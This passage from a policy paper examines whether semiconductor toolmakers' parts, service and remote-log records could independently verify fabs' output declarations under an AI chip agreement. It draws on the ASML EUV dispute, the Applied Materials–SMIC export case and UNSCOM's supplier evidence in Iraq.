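A fab that runs parts past their rated life uses fewer of them per wafer, so an inspector would underestimate its output. Sakai, Tsuchiyama and colleagues (2010), in *Advanced FD system for COC reduction and quality improvement*, got about 10% more life from polishing pads by measuring the wear and replacing a pad when it was worn, instead of after a set time. The fab in the example would need to make its rings last 20% longer to hide its whole excess. Worn rings can ruin chips near the wafer's edge, and Applied Materials warns customers that delaying or skipping maintenance eventually means longer stoppages. Parts can also fall short of their rated life, which can make an honest fab look guilty. The parts maker Plansee says in Semiconductor Digest that one implanter's filament could last up to 400 hours, but that fabs had to replace the source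 after 300 on average because of design flaws and inconsistent rebuilding. An inspector who used the 400-hour figure would overestimate the machine's running time by a third.

When parts are refurbished, deliveries may no longer match use. Applied Materials has cleaning methods that allow fabs to recycle some parts "many times over". If the worn part goes back to the toolmaker and returns as a delivery, the inspector can still count it, but must use the life of a refurbished part rather than a new one. If a local workshop cleans the part and returns it directly to the fab, the toolmaker has no record of it. In the example, the fab could hide its entire excess by getting one ring in six from such a workshop, because the toolmaker would then have supplied only 1,200 of the 1,440 rings.

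Test wafers can make an honest fab appear to have under-declared its output. Engineers run them after maintenance to check that a machine is working properly. They wear out parts just as product wafers do, but the fab would probably not declare them as output. At Atmel, every change of ion source required such a check, and doubling the life of the sources saved up to 20 checks a year on each implanter. If one pass in 20 is a test, a fab that declares only its product wafers will appear to have made about 5% more than it declared.

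Cleaning also wears out parts, because fabs clean etch chambers by running a plasma in them, which erodes the parts inside. Greene Tweed's *Chemraz® solutions are extending the service life of electrostatic chucks (ESCs)*, a page from a maker of seals, describes this damage to the chuck that holds the wafer. Plasma-Therm gives the example of 20 to 30 minutes of cleaning for every 10 hours of processing, which adds 3% to 5% to the plasma hours. This matters little if the proportion stays constant, but a chamber may also run cleaning cycles while idle, to stay ready for the next batch. The less a fab produces, the more of its wear comes from cleaning. Inspectors would particularly want to check a fab that declares a lot of idle capacity, and this extra wear would make a truthful declaration look false.

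Changes to the process can have a larger effect than all of these. A new recipe that needs four minutes of plasma instead of three wears out a third more rings for the same number of wafers. A better part can have the opposite effect, as with Cymer's longer-lasting laser component. Applied says that one customer's maintenance kits began to last two and a half times as long, so the customer would have needed 60% fewer of them for the same output. Axcelis' *Eterna ELS7 Source & Injector Package* (2025) advertises an ion source that lasts 20% longer on average than an earlier model "for standard recipe mixes". A fab with an unusual mix could get a quite different result.

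The toolmaker normally knows when it has redesigned a part, and its engineers can tell inspectors when to start using the new value of L. It is less likely to know that the fab has changed a recipe. A fab can also switch to a product with more layers, which changes p, and inspectors could not tell from the parts records whether it had done this or made more wafers.

### What visits and downtime add

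Fitting a part stops the machine. At Atmel, changing an ion source and testing the implanter took about five hours, and each machine lost nearly 200 hours a year this way. An inspector can therefore compare the parts a fab used with the stoppages needed to fit them. If the toolmaker's deliveries suggest that the fab used 1,440 rings but the service reports show only 1,200 ring changes, the other 240 may still be in storage, or the fab's own staff may have fitted them. The inspector can then ask the fab about those 240 rings. This comparison improves the estimate of N, but not of L or p.

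Downtime also limits how many wafers a fab could have made. Suppose the fab in the example has 75 etch chambers, each able to process 20 wafers an hour. The chambers would have to run for a total of 576,000 hours to give 288,000 wafers 40 passes each. If the toolmaker's logs show that they were out of action for 15% of the year, they were available for only about 558,000 hours, enough for at most about 279,000 wafers. The estimate from the rings must then be too high. The fab may still have made more wafers than it declared, but this check could keep an inspector from accusing it of making more than its machines could process.

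Counting visits alone is a poor way to estimate output. When Brannon and Carter changed their polishing process at Texas Instruments, the machine's average time between failures rose from the low 30s of hours to the high 40s, and its throughput rose by about 20%. A toolmaker would have seen roughly a third fewer breakdowns per hour of operation and might have guessed that the machine was less busy, even though it could process more wafers. Visits can also become more frequent without any increase in output. Semiconductor Digest's *Lam Research takes uniformity control to the edge* explains that chipmakers often add wet cleans, in which someone opens the chamber and washes it, to correct a gradual drift in its results. More demanding chips need these cleans more often.

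For some machines, the toolmaker has better evidence than parts and service visits. Applied's monitoring software tracks wafer output, along with the time between maintenance and the hours of downtime. In 2022 Applied had over 5,500 connected tools, roughly one in eight of its installed base. An inspector with access to that data would not need to estimate output from parts, but could still use parts orders to check the software's wafer count. A fab that tampered with the software would also have to explain any mismatch between that count and its orders for edge rings.

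### The memory downturn of 2022 and 2023

Toolmakers' accounts offer a rough test of whether sales of spare parts rise and fall with production. In late 2022, makers of the two main types of memory chip, DRAM and NAND, had far more stock than they could sell. According to Lam Research's *LRCX Q2 2023 Earnings Call* (2023), they responded by running their fabs below capacity and buying fewer new machines. If processing wafers wears out parts, sales of spares should have fallen.

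Lam Research's *LRCX Q3 2023 Earnings Call* (2023) puts revenue from customer support at about $1.6 billion for the first quarter of 2023, 7% less than in the quarter before. Lam's finance chief said that lower utilisation at memory makers had hurt both spares and service. Zacks' *Lam Research (LRCX) Q4 Earnings & Revenues Beat, Fall Y/Y* puts total revenue for the next quarter at $3.21 billion, including $1.71 billion from new systems. This leaves about $1.5 billion for support, roughly 13% less than two quarters earlier.

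However, support revenue for early 2023 was still 14% higher than a year earlier, which could be mistaken for a sign that Lam's customers were busier. One reason for the increase is that the support division also sells upgrades and a line of machines called Reliant, mainly for older types of chip, and revenue from both rose that quarter. Lam also had nearly 40% more equipment installed at memory makers than in the previous downturn, so more machines needed parts even if each did less work. On the other hand, the United States had just restricted sales of parts and services to some Chinese fabs. That would have reduced Lam's revenue from those fabs whether or not they made fewer wafers, so it is impossible to tell how much of the 13% came from lower output.

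Applied's total moved in the wrong direction, with services revenue reaching a record $1.46 billion in the summer of 2023. Applied Materials (2023) told analysts that one-off sales of spares, which depend on how busy the fabs are, were "significantly lower", but that sales of equipment for older 200-millimetre wafers, which Applied includes in its services division, had more than made up for this. Applied Materials' *Q4 Fiscal 2023 Earnings Call* (2023) reports that services revenue grew by 3% over the whole year, while the installed base grew by 5%. Revenue per tool therefore fell by about 2%, which is in the right direction but far too small a change to infer much about production from.

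Subscriptions also weakened the link between revenue and wafer output, because customers keep paying for them in a slump. They brought in 63% of Applied's revenue from parts and services in 2023. The company's figures for an earlier memory downturn show that one-off sales fell by around 10% between the last quarter of its 2018 financial year and the last quarter of 2019, while subscriptions grew by around 6%. Total revenue from parts and services did not fall, even though fewer wafers entered production.

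The 2019 split is the best public evidence for the link between parts and wafers, but it supports only the direction of that link. Applied did not give a matching figure for the drop in wafers at the same customers, so nobody can use the 10% to check the formula. A fall in sales can also exaggerate a fall in use. Suppose a fab that normally uses 120 parts a month cuts production by 20% and also decides to hold 60 fewer spares. Over the next three months it uses 288 parts instead of 360 but orders only 228, so the toolmaker's parts sales to the fab drop by 37%. Revenue figures don't include stock levels, so they can't separate the fall in use from the cut in spares.

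The toolmakers' own files could still give a better result, because revenue combines many fabs, parts and prices, while an inspector would look at one type of part in one fab. Applied or Lam could run a proper test in private, using connected tools for which it has both a wafer count and a parts history, to see how well the parts history predicts the wafer count. Parts records would be quite a strong check on a declaration if the error were 5%, but hardly worth collecting if it were 30%.

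### From wafers to AI chips

Even a perfect estimate would give only the number of wafers that went through a tool. An edge ring wears out the same way whether the wafer carries phone processors or AI processors, if the recipe is the same. The 48,000 undeclared wafers in the example could hold nearly 2.9 million working AI processors, at 60 per wafer, or none if the fab had only made more phone chips than it admitted. Failed wafers add uncertainty, because a wafer scrapped halfway through production has already made half its passes.

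A parts estimate could show that a fab had probably processed more wafers than it declared, and roughly when, but inspectors would still have to find out where the wafers went. An agreement that limits AI chips would also need other evidence of what was on the wafers, such as the chip samples that Wasil and colleagues suggest or the chip tracking that Koopmanschap and Barten favour.

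## When a toolmaker's record counts as independent

The estimates so far assume the toolmaker's figures are accurate. But if the fab supplied those figures, or the toolmaker adjusted them to please a customer, they would match the declaration however many wafers the fab had made.

A record corroborates a declaration if the two agree and would probably have disagreed had the declaration been false. The second condition is harder to meet. A photocopy of the fab's production log, for example, is worthless as a check because it would agree with the declaration even if the declaration were false.

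### Three tests

An inspector can judge a toolmaker's record by asking about three things:

- separate origin: did the toolmaker observe the fact, or copy it from the fab?
- separate control: can the fab alter or withhold the record?
- separate interest: does the toolmaker gain if the record agrees with the declaration?

A toolmaker that passes all three tests is an independent source. It may pass for one fact and fail for another, even when both are in the same document.

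Suppose a toolmaker ships 100 edge rings to a fab. Its own staff packed them, so it knows first-hand that they left, but it did not see the fab use them. The fab cannot change the toolmaker's files, though it decides how many rings to order and may buy others elsewhere. The toolmaker could falsify the shipment record to protect a good customer, but it would also have to change the invoice and the stock count, and the carrier could still contradict it. Outsiders can sometimes trace a delivery too. Techzine's *ASML supplied essential component to military institute in China* reports that the Dutch news programme Nieuwsuur traced an ASML component to a Chinese military research institute. The article also gives 5 February 2024 as the date ASML delivered a DUV scanner to a quantum institute in Shenzhen.

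A visit report is good evidence that the machine was there, because an engineer saw it, but it may be poor evidence of output. If the fab reset the wafer counter that morning and the engineer copies the count from the machine's screen, the report will contain a false number recorded in good faith. The fab also decides when to let the engineer in, and if it has to sign the report, it can ask for changes first. The engineer may see the same customer every day and be reluctant to embarrass it.

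Remote logs are harder to classify. The toolmaker's software counts the wafers, which suggests a separate origin, but it runs on a machine that the fab owns. If the fab's staff can edit the counter, the toolmaker only receives a copy of what they typed. Toolmakers have had little commercial reason to guard against this, except where they bill by use, as Cymer does under its OnPulse contract. The fab can also cut or filter the connection. However, the log is generated automatically, so an employee of the toolmaker who wanted to help the fab would have to alter it deliberately.

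The date of a record also matters. A visit report from 2024 is more credible than a letter the toolmaker writes in 2026 about the same visit, because in 2024 nobody knew the visit would matter. Visit reports would lose part of this advantage once an agreement was in force and everyone knew that inspectors might read them.

### How much agreement is worth

Suppose an inspector initially thinks there is a 10% chance that a declaration is false. Suppose also that the toolmaker's record matches 95% of true declarations, since honest records contain errors, and 20% of false ones. Out of 1,000 declarations, 900 are true and the record matches 855 of them. The other 100 are false and the record matches 20 of them. If the record matches a declaration, the chance that the declaration is false is 20 in 875, or 2.3%.

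If the record agrees with false declarations 90% of the time, it agrees with 90 of the 100 false ones. A declaration that matches the record then has a 90 in 945 chance of being false, or 9.5%, so the inspector has learned almost nothing from the match.

| Chance that the record agrees with a false declaration | Chance of falsehood if the record agrees | Chance of falsehood if it disagrees |
|---|---|---|
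| 20% | 2.3% | 64% |
| 60% | 6.6% | 47% |
| 90% | 9.5% | 18% |

Even an honest toolmaker can end up in the middle row. The edge-ring estimate had an error of about 14.5%, so inspectors who wanted honest fabs to pass 95% of the time would have to tolerate an apparent excess of up to 24%. A fab that made 20% more than it declared would then pass about 60% of the time. The chance of passing would fall to 20% only if the fab made about 36% more than it declared.

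A record that a fab can get altered can be as poor a check as an inaccurate one. Suppose the record is accurate enough for the top row, but a cheating fab has a 50% chance of getting it altered. The record then agrees with a false declaration whenever the fab succeeds and 20% of the time when it fails, which again averages 60%.

More records help only if one can be wrong without the others being wrong too. If two records each belong in the top row, their errors are unrelated, and both agree with the factory's declaration, the chance that the declaration is false falls to about 0.5%. But if the visit report and the remote log both take their figure from the same wafer counter, tampering with that counter corrupts both, and the chance stays at 2.3%.

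### The suspected EUV scanner in China

A dispute in 2026 was something like a public test of a toolmaker's records, although it concerned a machine's location rather than its output. ASML has never had permission to sell EUV scanners to China. In a series of meetings, US commerce secretary Howard Lutnick told ASML's leaders he was concerned that one might have got there anyway. The matter became public on 19 June, when Hawkins and Leonard reported on the meetings for Bloomberg in *US tells ASML it’s concerned China may have top chip tool*.

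After a meeting with Lutnick in April, ASML started circulating a document in Washington titled "No indication of any ASML EUV System in China". According to the document, 314 EUV scanners were in operation and 26 had been decommissioned, and none were in China. ASML said it could automatically detect abnormal behaviour or a loss of connectivity in its scanners, and that customers could not move one without its help because the machines need specialised handling.

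Senior US officials, speaking anonymously, told Hawkins and Leonard they had evidence that ASML had shipped to China both components that could be used in EUV scanners and special equipment for transporting the scanners. The officials refused several requests to show the evidence, citing the sensitivity of the information and its sources. They also declined to say whether they had seen evidence of a scanner in China. ASML denied the allegations. *ASML denies selling EUV chipmaking tool to China* (Shah, Dey and Peverieri) quotes a statement to Reuters in which the company said it had never shipped an EUV machine there, or any part or equipment "specially designed" for use in one.

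ASML's figures are at least consistent with one another. The Economist's *Has China obtained the world’s most important machine?* reports that the company claims to know the exact location of all 340 EUV machines it has produced, which is the sum of 314 and 26. In conference slides from early 2023, ASML counted 190 scanners shipped. It would therefore have had to ship about 150 more in three years, or 50 a year, and anyone can compare that rate with the sales it reports to shareholders.

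The files behind the document could establish much more. For each working scanner, ASML should be able to produce a serial number, an address, the time of the last data transfer and the date of the last engineer's visit. If a scanner sent data from Taiwan this morning and an ASML engineer worked on it there last week, it is not in Shenzhen. The 26 decommissioned scanners are harder to verify because they presumably send no data. ASML would need to show who dismantled them and where the pieces went.

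Spot checks would be a poor way to test the list. If one of the 340 scanners were missing, inspectors who visited 100 at random would have only a 29% chance of picking it. They would do better to ask every owner to confirm its machines, since only a few companies have any. Baazil and Koc (2025), in *De belangrijkste machine ter wereld*, a Dutch book about the international struggle over ASML, put the price of a scanner at around €350 million, so a missing one should be noticeable in its owner's accounts.

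ASML's document passes the tests of origin and control fairly well. The company observes its own machines, and a customer that cut the connection would set off an alarm. The document is good evidence that no customer secretly sold a scanner, because ASML would probably have noticed.

But the US officials suspected ASML itself of bad faith. ASML would presumably have issued the same document if it had helped to move a scanner, so the document is almost no evidence that it didn't. The point that customers can't move a scanner without ASML doesn't clear ASML either, because it makes ASML the only company that could have done it.

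The two sides' claims also differed slightly. The officials spoke of components that *could* be used in EUV scanners, while ASML denied shipping any *specially designed* for them. Both statements could be true of a component that fits both EUV and DUV machines, and ASML can still legally sell many DUV parts to China. Some experts in The Economist's article think EUV-related parts might have reached China through ASML's suppliers or other third parties. ASML's service files might not record such a delivery.

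Above all, nobody gave ASML a specific claim to check. With a serial number, a date or an address, it could have looked up one machine and shown where it was. Instead it had to prove that no advanced machine had reached China, and Hawkins and Leonard found it unclear what information would have satisfied the Trump administration. The officials may well have good evidence that they cannot reveal without exposing a source. But outsiders cannot apply any of the three tests to evidence they have not seen, and the officials also have an interest, since they want tighter controls on ASML's business in China. DutchNews' *ASML denies US accusation an advanced machine reached China* (2026) notes that the United States had voiced similar suspicions before without producing evidence.

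The Dutch trade minister, Sjoerd Sjoerdsma, went to Washington in late June to argue that his government strictly enforced its export controls. On 2 July he told The Economist that the Netherlands was not currently investigating the allegation. By then ASML had asked repeatedly for evidence and received none. Some people briefed on the claim called it "unverified" yet "not unfounded", while many industry experts thought it highly unlikely that an entire scanner had gone to China. There appears to have been no public resolution since.

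An outside body with access to ASML's files and its customers' fabs could probably have settled the question of the 340 scanners within weeks. The question of parts would have taken longer and might have had no clear answer.

### What a toolmaker stands to lose

ASML had a lot of money at stake. It expected about 20% of its 2026 revenue to come from China, according to Hawkins and Leonard. Techzine's *U.S. concerned about possible ASML EUV leak to China* reports that China's share of ASML's system sales fell from a recent 36% to 19% in the first quarter of 2026. Congress was also considering the MATCH Act, which would press allies to restrict sales and servicing of chipmaking tools in China. These interests give outsiders a reason to want the underlying files, though they don't show that ASML's document was wrong.

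The best-documented example of what such an interest can do involves Applied Materials and the Chinese chipmaker SMIC. On 25 September 2020, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), which enforces US export controls, told Applied that it needed a licence to send SMIC certain equipment, including ion implanters. In December BIS added SMIC to its Entity List, which extended the requirement to everything subject to US export rules. Applied requested licences, but while it waited, it moved part of the assembly and testing of SMIC's implanters from Massachusetts to South Korea and shipped them from there without a licence.

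Applied's trade staff had concluded that the work in Korea turned the implanters into foreign products. BIS rejected this because production had begun in the United States and nearly all the parts came from there. BIS's *Order Relating to Applied Materials Inc. and Applied Materials Korea* (2026) counts 56 violations between November 2020 and July 2022 (54 shipments and two attempts), worth about $126 million in total. Applied admitted the conduct and agreed to pay $252.5 million, twice that value and the maximum the law allows.

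The order quotes internal Applied documents that openly discuss the motive. In January 2021, a manager wrote that SMIC had several of Applied's competitors "knocking on their door" and offering immediate delivery. Applied stood to lose $112 million to $150 million a year in implanter revenue, and over $1 billion a year in total if SMIC took all its business elsewhere. The penalty was about a quarter of that yearly total.

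Applied's compliance software automatically blocked shipments to SMIC, but staff overrode the block by hand when a shipment met the criteria on their checklist.

Accounts differ on how deliberate this was. Applied Materials (2026) attributes the shipments to a "misunderstanding" of the regulations, and BIS uses the same word in its order. The law firm Arnold & Porter says in *BIS Announces $252.5 Million Settlement with Applied Materials over Alleged Unauthorized Reexports* (2026) that BIS cited evidence of "active evasion". The Justice Department and the Securities and Exchange Commission closed their own investigations without action. BIS (2026) announced that the compliance employees and senior executives responsible no longer worked for the company. The distinction matters less to an inspector than it would in court, because a company that has sincerely convinced itself of a convenient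 conclusion is no more reliable a source than one that knows the conclusion is false.

However, the shipping records seem to have been reliable. BIS was able to publish a schedule listing the date, value, model and destination of each shipment, including the SMIC subsidiary that received it. Applied's interest in keeping SMIC as a customer distorted its judgement about whether it needed a licence, but BIS does not accuse it of falsifying where the machines went.

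Inspectors should therefore ask toolmakers for dates, serial numbers and counter readings, and compare these with the declaration themselves. A toolmaker's statement that its files are "consistent with" a declaration is the sort of judgement that went wrong at Applied. BIS had the FBI's help and the power to punish Applied, but an international inspectorate might have to rely on whatever files the toolmaker chose to hand over.

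### Loyalty to a home state

A toolmaker has a reason to protect a Chinese fab that brings it revenue. But its home government, which could be a party to the agreement, may give it a reason to work against the fab.

The settlement gave the US government more power over Applied. The company has to audit its exports of chipmaking equipment to and within China for 2026 and 2027 and send BIS the results. The order also includes a three-year export ban, which BIS has suspended but can activate if Applied fails to pay the penalty or complete the audits. Applied earned about 90% of its revenue abroad in the period of the violations, so a ban would be ruinous.

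Chinese officials can also see from the order how much the US government has learned about SMIC. BIS states that SMIC bought 180 tools from Applied between 2016 and 2020 for about $1.4 billion, and that many of them are still running. These figures are the start of a tool inventory for a Chinese chipmaker, and a foreign government published them after investigating the chipmaker's supplier.

ASML is Dutch, but China has reasons to doubt its neutrality too. Baazil and Koc write that ASML employees told Dutch officials the company could stop its EUV scanners remotely if China invaded Taiwan, and that a Taiwanese minister later confirmed this "kill switch" exists. Their book draws on more than a hundred sources who spoke on background, and ASML did not cooperate, so the details deserve some caution. But a Chinese official who believed the story would hardly trust ASML to be neutral with data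 about Chinese fabs.

American officials accuse ASML of putting short-term profit in China ahead of national security. According to The Economist, China has recently given itself the power to penalise foreign companies that comply with American sanctions or export controls. ASML is therefore under pressure from both governments, which does not make it neutral. American officials could say that records supporting a Chinese fab's declaration were influenced by ASML's revenue from China, while Chinese officials could attribute records contradicting it to American pressure.

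### The view from China of a fab in Arizona

Suppose an agreement covers the United States and China, and China wants to check an Arizona fab's declaration. The fab has etchers from Lam and Applied and scanners from ASML. Its visit reports and remote logs would look just like those from a fab in Shanghai. The engineers would have seen the machines first-hand, and the fab would have the same opportunities to tamper with a counter or block a connection.

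Applied would do much worse on the interest test in Arizona than in Shanghai. At a Shanghai fab, an American toolmaker's revenue gives it a reason to hide a false declaration, but loyalty to its home state gives it a reason to expose one. In Arizona, both are reasons to hide it, since exposing the fab would lose Applied a customer and embarrass its own government. China might also suspect that Washington could order the company to keep quiet. It could reasonably assume that Applied's records would agree with a false declaration 90% of the time, which would make their agreement nearly worthless as evidence.

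A toolmaker that favours the fab gives stronger evidence when it contradicts a declaration than when it agrees with one. Suppose 100 of 1,000 declarations are false, and the toolmaker contradicts 10% of the false ones and 1% of the true ones. It would then contradict 10 false declarations and 9 true ones. A contradiction would therefore raise the chance that a declaration is false from 10% to 53%, while agreement would lower it only to 9.2%. If Applied's files showed more wafers than the Arizona fab had declared, China would have good reason to take them seriously, but it could not count on ever seeing such files.

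Records from several countries might help. Suppose American, Dutch and Japanese toolmakers would each go along with a false declaration 60% of the time. If they decided separately, all three would do so only about 22% of the time, and their agreement would cut the chance that the declaration was false to 2.7%. If they all gave in to the same pressure from Washington, their three records would be little better evidence than one. The real situation is probably somewhere in between. The Netherlands and Japan restrict exports to China alongside the United States, but Hawkins and Leonard report that they have resisted some American demands, such as a ban on their engineers servicing certain restricted machines already in China.

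China could rely less on the toolmakers' goodwill by asking for a copy of each log entry as soon as the machine sends it. The toolmaker could not then adjust the figures after seeing the declaration, although the fab could still tamper with the counter. The Arizona fab would presumably be as reluctant to send its production data to Beijing as a Shanghai fab would be to send its data to Washington.

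## Supplier records in past weapons inspections

Weapons inspectors have used suppliers' records to check a state's declarations. The clearest case is Iraq in 1995, where information from foreign companies helped expose a biological weapons programme.

After the 1991 Gulf War, the UN Security Council ordered Iraq to give up its chemical and biological weapons and its longer-range missiles. It created the United Nations Special Commission (UNSCOM) to verify Iraq's declarations and oversee the destruction of these weapons. For nearly four years, Iraq maintained that its biological work had been a small research project with ten staff, who had written ten papers and made no weapons.

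### The missing growth medium

Growth medium is the nutrient mixture in which laboratories grow bacteria. Hospitals need small amounts to diagnose infections, while a plant making biological weapons needs it in bulk. UNSCOM's *Report of the Secretary-General on the status of the implementation* (10 April 1995) describes how an Iraqi import agency bought nearly 39 tons of it in 1988. Iraq acknowledged the purchase and said it was for hospitals. But Iraq also declared that its hospitals used less than 200 kilograms a year, so 39 tons would have lasted them about 195 years, and the manufacturer guaranteed the medium for only four to five years.

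UNSCOM found about 22 tons still in storage, which left 17 tons missing. Iraq's explanations did not hold up well.

| Iraq's explanation | What UNSCOM found |
|---|---|
| The medium was for hospital diagnosis | The order left out the types that hospitals used most |
| The quantity and packaging were a one-off mistake | Iraq bought more in 1989 and 1990, some of it also in large packages |
| The missing 17 tons went to hospitals, where rioters destroyed it after the war | Iraq never resupplied those hospitals, although it had tons of the same medium in good condition |
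| Documents showed deliveries to a health ministry store and regional health centres | Iraq later admitted that it had "recreated" the documents |

Iraq said that no growth medium had gone to regions without riots, such as Baghdad. UNSCOM concluded that there was a high risk that Iraq had used some of its purchases to make biological weapons.

UNSCOM did not name the sellers in its account of the missing medium. The *Fifteenth quarterly report* (2003) of UNMOVIC, UNSCOM's successor, is more explicit about the sources of its evidence, which included information from former suppliers about particular equipment and "large quantities of bacterial growth media". It is unclear how much of the 39-ton figure came from suppliers and how much from Iraq's own admissions, so the figure probably shouldn't be attributed to suppliers alone.

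Sellers could also report orders they had not filled. Iraq tried to buy anthrax strains known to be suitable for weapons, and denied it even after the potential supplier had confirmed the attempt to UNSCOM. Delivery records alone might never have revealed the attempt.

### Iraq's admission

Iraq did not concede as soon as UNSCOM published the figures. In late May its deputy prime minister, Tariq Aziz, told UNSCOM's chairman that Iraq would address the biological issue in late June if it saw good prospects of an end to sanctions. UNSCOM's *Ninth report of the Executive Chairman of the Special Commission* (1995), of 20 June, notes that governments had meanwhile sent more documents that strengthened the case against Iraq.

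On 1 July 1995, Iraq admitted in a short oral presentation that it had run an offensive biological weapons programme. It said it had produced large quantities of two agents at Al Hakam, a site it had previously described as an animal feed plant, but denied putting them into weapons. UNMOVIC attributes the admission to pressure from UNSCOM. The supplier evidence was part of that pressure, but Iraq also hoped to end sanctions, so it is hard to say how much the evidence contributed.

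Iraq then had to put its new account in writing. In October, UNSCOM's second *Report of the Secretary-General on the status of the implementation* (1995) described a "strong suspicion" that Iraq had manipulated its figures for agent production and medium consumption to explain the missing tons. A chip factory could likewise adjust its declaration to match the toolmaker's parts figures if it learned them first, so inspectors should get the declaration before they reveal those figures.

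On 7 August, General Hussein Kamel, who had run Iraq's weapons programmes for much of their history, left for Jordan. Ten days later, Iraq withdrew its latest declaration and admitted that it had filled 166 bombs and 25 missile warheads with biological agents. It later declared at least 19,000 litres of concentrated botulinum toxin and 8,500 litres of concentrated anthrax. The sellers' information had helped to expose the production, but Iraq admitted to the finished weapons only after Kamel left.

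In December, UNSCOM (1995) reported that Iraq's new draft declaration still conflicted in important respects with information from governments and with UNSCOM's own findings. Inspectors wanted a material balance, an account that compares everything a programme acquired or made with everything it used, destroyed or still has. UNSCOM's *Disarmament* (1999) concluded that there was "no firm basis for either side of such a balance" in the biological area. Supplier records had shown that Iraq's early declarations were false, but they could not establish that a later one was complete.

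### Why the sellers' information was useful

The sale took place three years before UNSCOM existed, so a seller who recorded it at the time had no reason to tailor the record to a dispute with inspectors. Iraq produced its "recreated" hospital documents during the dispute. Iraq also claimed that the riots had destroyed the hospitals' paperwork along with the medium, but it could not say the same of a file in a foreign company's office.

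Sellers had little reason to exaggerate their sales to Iraq, since by 1995 the trade was embarrassing. Hansard (1995), the record of the British parliament, shows a minister declining to comment in detail on what UNSCOM had told the government about companies that traded with Iraq. UNMOVIC deliberately left suppliers' names out of its published history of Iraq's procurement. Because a seller might well want to hide such a sale, its confirmation that the sale took place is more credible.

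It also helped that the evidence was in kilograms, because UNSCOM could compare the purchase directly with what hospitals used. The packages were also much larger than hospitals would need. Medium spoils quickly once opened, so hospitals normally receive it in packages of a kilogram or less, but Iraq's 1988 purchase came in drums of 25 to 100 kilograms. Financial records are harder to interpret. Documents from Iraq's main chemical weapons plant showed at least $100 million of undeclared procurement. This proved that the declaration was incomplete, but the sum didn't show what Iraq had bought. An inspector with only the invoices from a fixed-price service contract would have a similar problem.

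Inspectors can also use physical quantities to calculate how much a programme could have made. UNSCOM reported in October 1995 that Iraq had possessed over 200 tons each of two ingredients of the nerve agent VX, enough to make more than 400 tonnes of it. By 1999, Iraq had declared making 3.9 tonnes, less than 1% of that amount. Iraq claimed to have destroyed the rest of the ingredients, which could explain the difference, but UNSCOM had no conclusive evidence of this. The supply figures were most useful when combined with other evidence. In its review of the VX investigation, the United Nations (2005) lists suppliers' information alongside documents, interviews, defectors' accounts and chemical samples.

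UNSCOM tried a similar calculation with bomb parts. Iraq had made 1,550 R-400 bombs and had blown up many of them so thoroughly that inspectors could not account for about 500. UNSCOM asked for records of the parachute tail sections, because the number of tails would limit the number of bombs Iraq could have built. It acknowledged that this would not show how many of the bombs had contained biological agents. Similarly, edge rings would not show how many of a factory's chips were AI chips.

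Years later, a former member of Iraq's biological programme told the Iraq Survey Group, a US-led team that investigated Iraq's weapons programmes after the 2003 invasion, that Iraq had used about 550 kilograms of a medium called peptone to make undeclared anthrax. Iraq had declared this peptone "lost". This is one person's account, and the amount is equal to only about 3% of the missing 17 tons of medium. A seller's file could not have shown this use, because the seller did not know what Iraq did with the medium after delivery.

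### Export reports to the nuclear agency

Asking sellers about old transactions is slow. In January 1999, UNSCOM was still waiting for several governments to answer its questions about Iraq's foreign purchases. The work would have been easier if exporting states had reported the sales as they happened.

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) checks that states do not divert civilian nuclear material to weapons. Baker recounts that its older inspections concentrated on facilities that states had declared, and that Iraq came close to building nuclear weapons despite these inspections. In response, governments strengthened the system considerably, partly through the Additional Protocol, an agreement that gives the IAEA more information and access in the states that adopt it. The IAEA approved the model text in 1997.

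Under Article 2.a.(ix) of that text, a state reports every quarter on its exports of the nuclear equipment and materials listed in Annex II, such as reactor components and parts for the centrifuges that enrich uranium. It gives the type of item, the quantity, the date and the intended place of use in the receiving country. If the IAEA asks, the importing state has to confirm what the exporter reported. If the exporter reports 200 centrifuge parts and the importer confirms only 150, the IAEA knows which shipment to investigate, though not yet which state is wrong.

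The importing state does not have to volunteer this information, so the IAEA needs an exporter's report to ask about before it can make the comparison. There may be no report if the exporting country has no Additional Protocol in force. Annex II also covers only items made or prepared for nuclear use, which excludes many general-purpose machines and materials that a weapons programme could buy.

A chip agreement could adopt the same procedure for lithography scanners and etch chambers. The Netherlands, for example, would report each scanner it exported to China, and China would confirm its arrival on request. That would help inspectors check a fab's list of tools, but it would reveal little about how heavily the fab used them. Export reports would also miss repairs made with parts from a toolmaker's local warehouse. To track use, the agreement would need to cover service visits and parts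 deliveries within the importing country too.

The IAEA also collects information directly from companies. In the mid-2000s, after the exposure of the black market in nuclear technology run by the Pakistani metallurgist A. Q. Khan, it began asking companies to voluntarily report suspicious purchase enquiries. A manufacturer might pass on a request for specialised pumps from an unknown trading firm, even if it had refused the order. Like the attempted anthrax purchase in Iraq, such an enquiry can reveal what a state is looking for before anyone sells it.

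The results of this work are largely confidential, so outsiders can't tell how often it has led the IAEA to undeclared activities. Participation is voluntary, which is a weakness because a company that wants a sale has a reason not to report the customer. A similar arrangement with toolmakers would still take little effort to try. If an unfamiliar dealer asked ASML for a major EUV module, the request would be worth investigating even if ASML refused it.

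### Differences between sales and servicing

Unlike a sale, servicing continues for as long as a machine is in use. The 1988 purchase showed that Iraq had acquired the medium, but not when Iraq used it. Iraq later declared that it began producing anthrax at Al Hakam in May 1989 and made most of it in 1990. If a foreign company had regularly serviced the fermenters (the tanks in which the bacteria grew), its visit reports could have helped UNSCOM check those dates.

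But no foreign supplier ever visited Al Hakam. Iraq bought a fermenter for the site with an end-user certificate that named a different location and organisation, and it falsified the import information for spare parts in a similar way. A seller's records could therefore describe the goods accurately but give the wrong destination. A fab would find it much harder to hide where an EUV scanner went, because the toolmaker's engineers work on it every day. It might be able to hide where it used simple parts that its own staff can fit, such as edge rings.

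In December 1994, UNSCOM began intensive inspections, partly to examine the files of organisations that imported and maintained biological equipment in Iraq. Those organisations were presumably Iraqi, so the government could have altered or destroyed their files.

The discrepancy in Iraq was also far larger than most fabs would need to create. If hospitals had used ten times as much medium as Iraq declared, the 1988 purchase would still have lasted nearly 20 years, so UNSCOM could have been very wrong about normal consumption and still reached the right conclusion. A fab, however, legitimately uses thousands of edge rings, and a 20% excess could easily be an error in the estimate. The Iraqi case is therefore little help in judging whether inspectors could use parts records to catch a fab that modestly under-reports its output. It is more relevant to a fab that claims to be almost idle but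 keeps ordering enough parts for full production.

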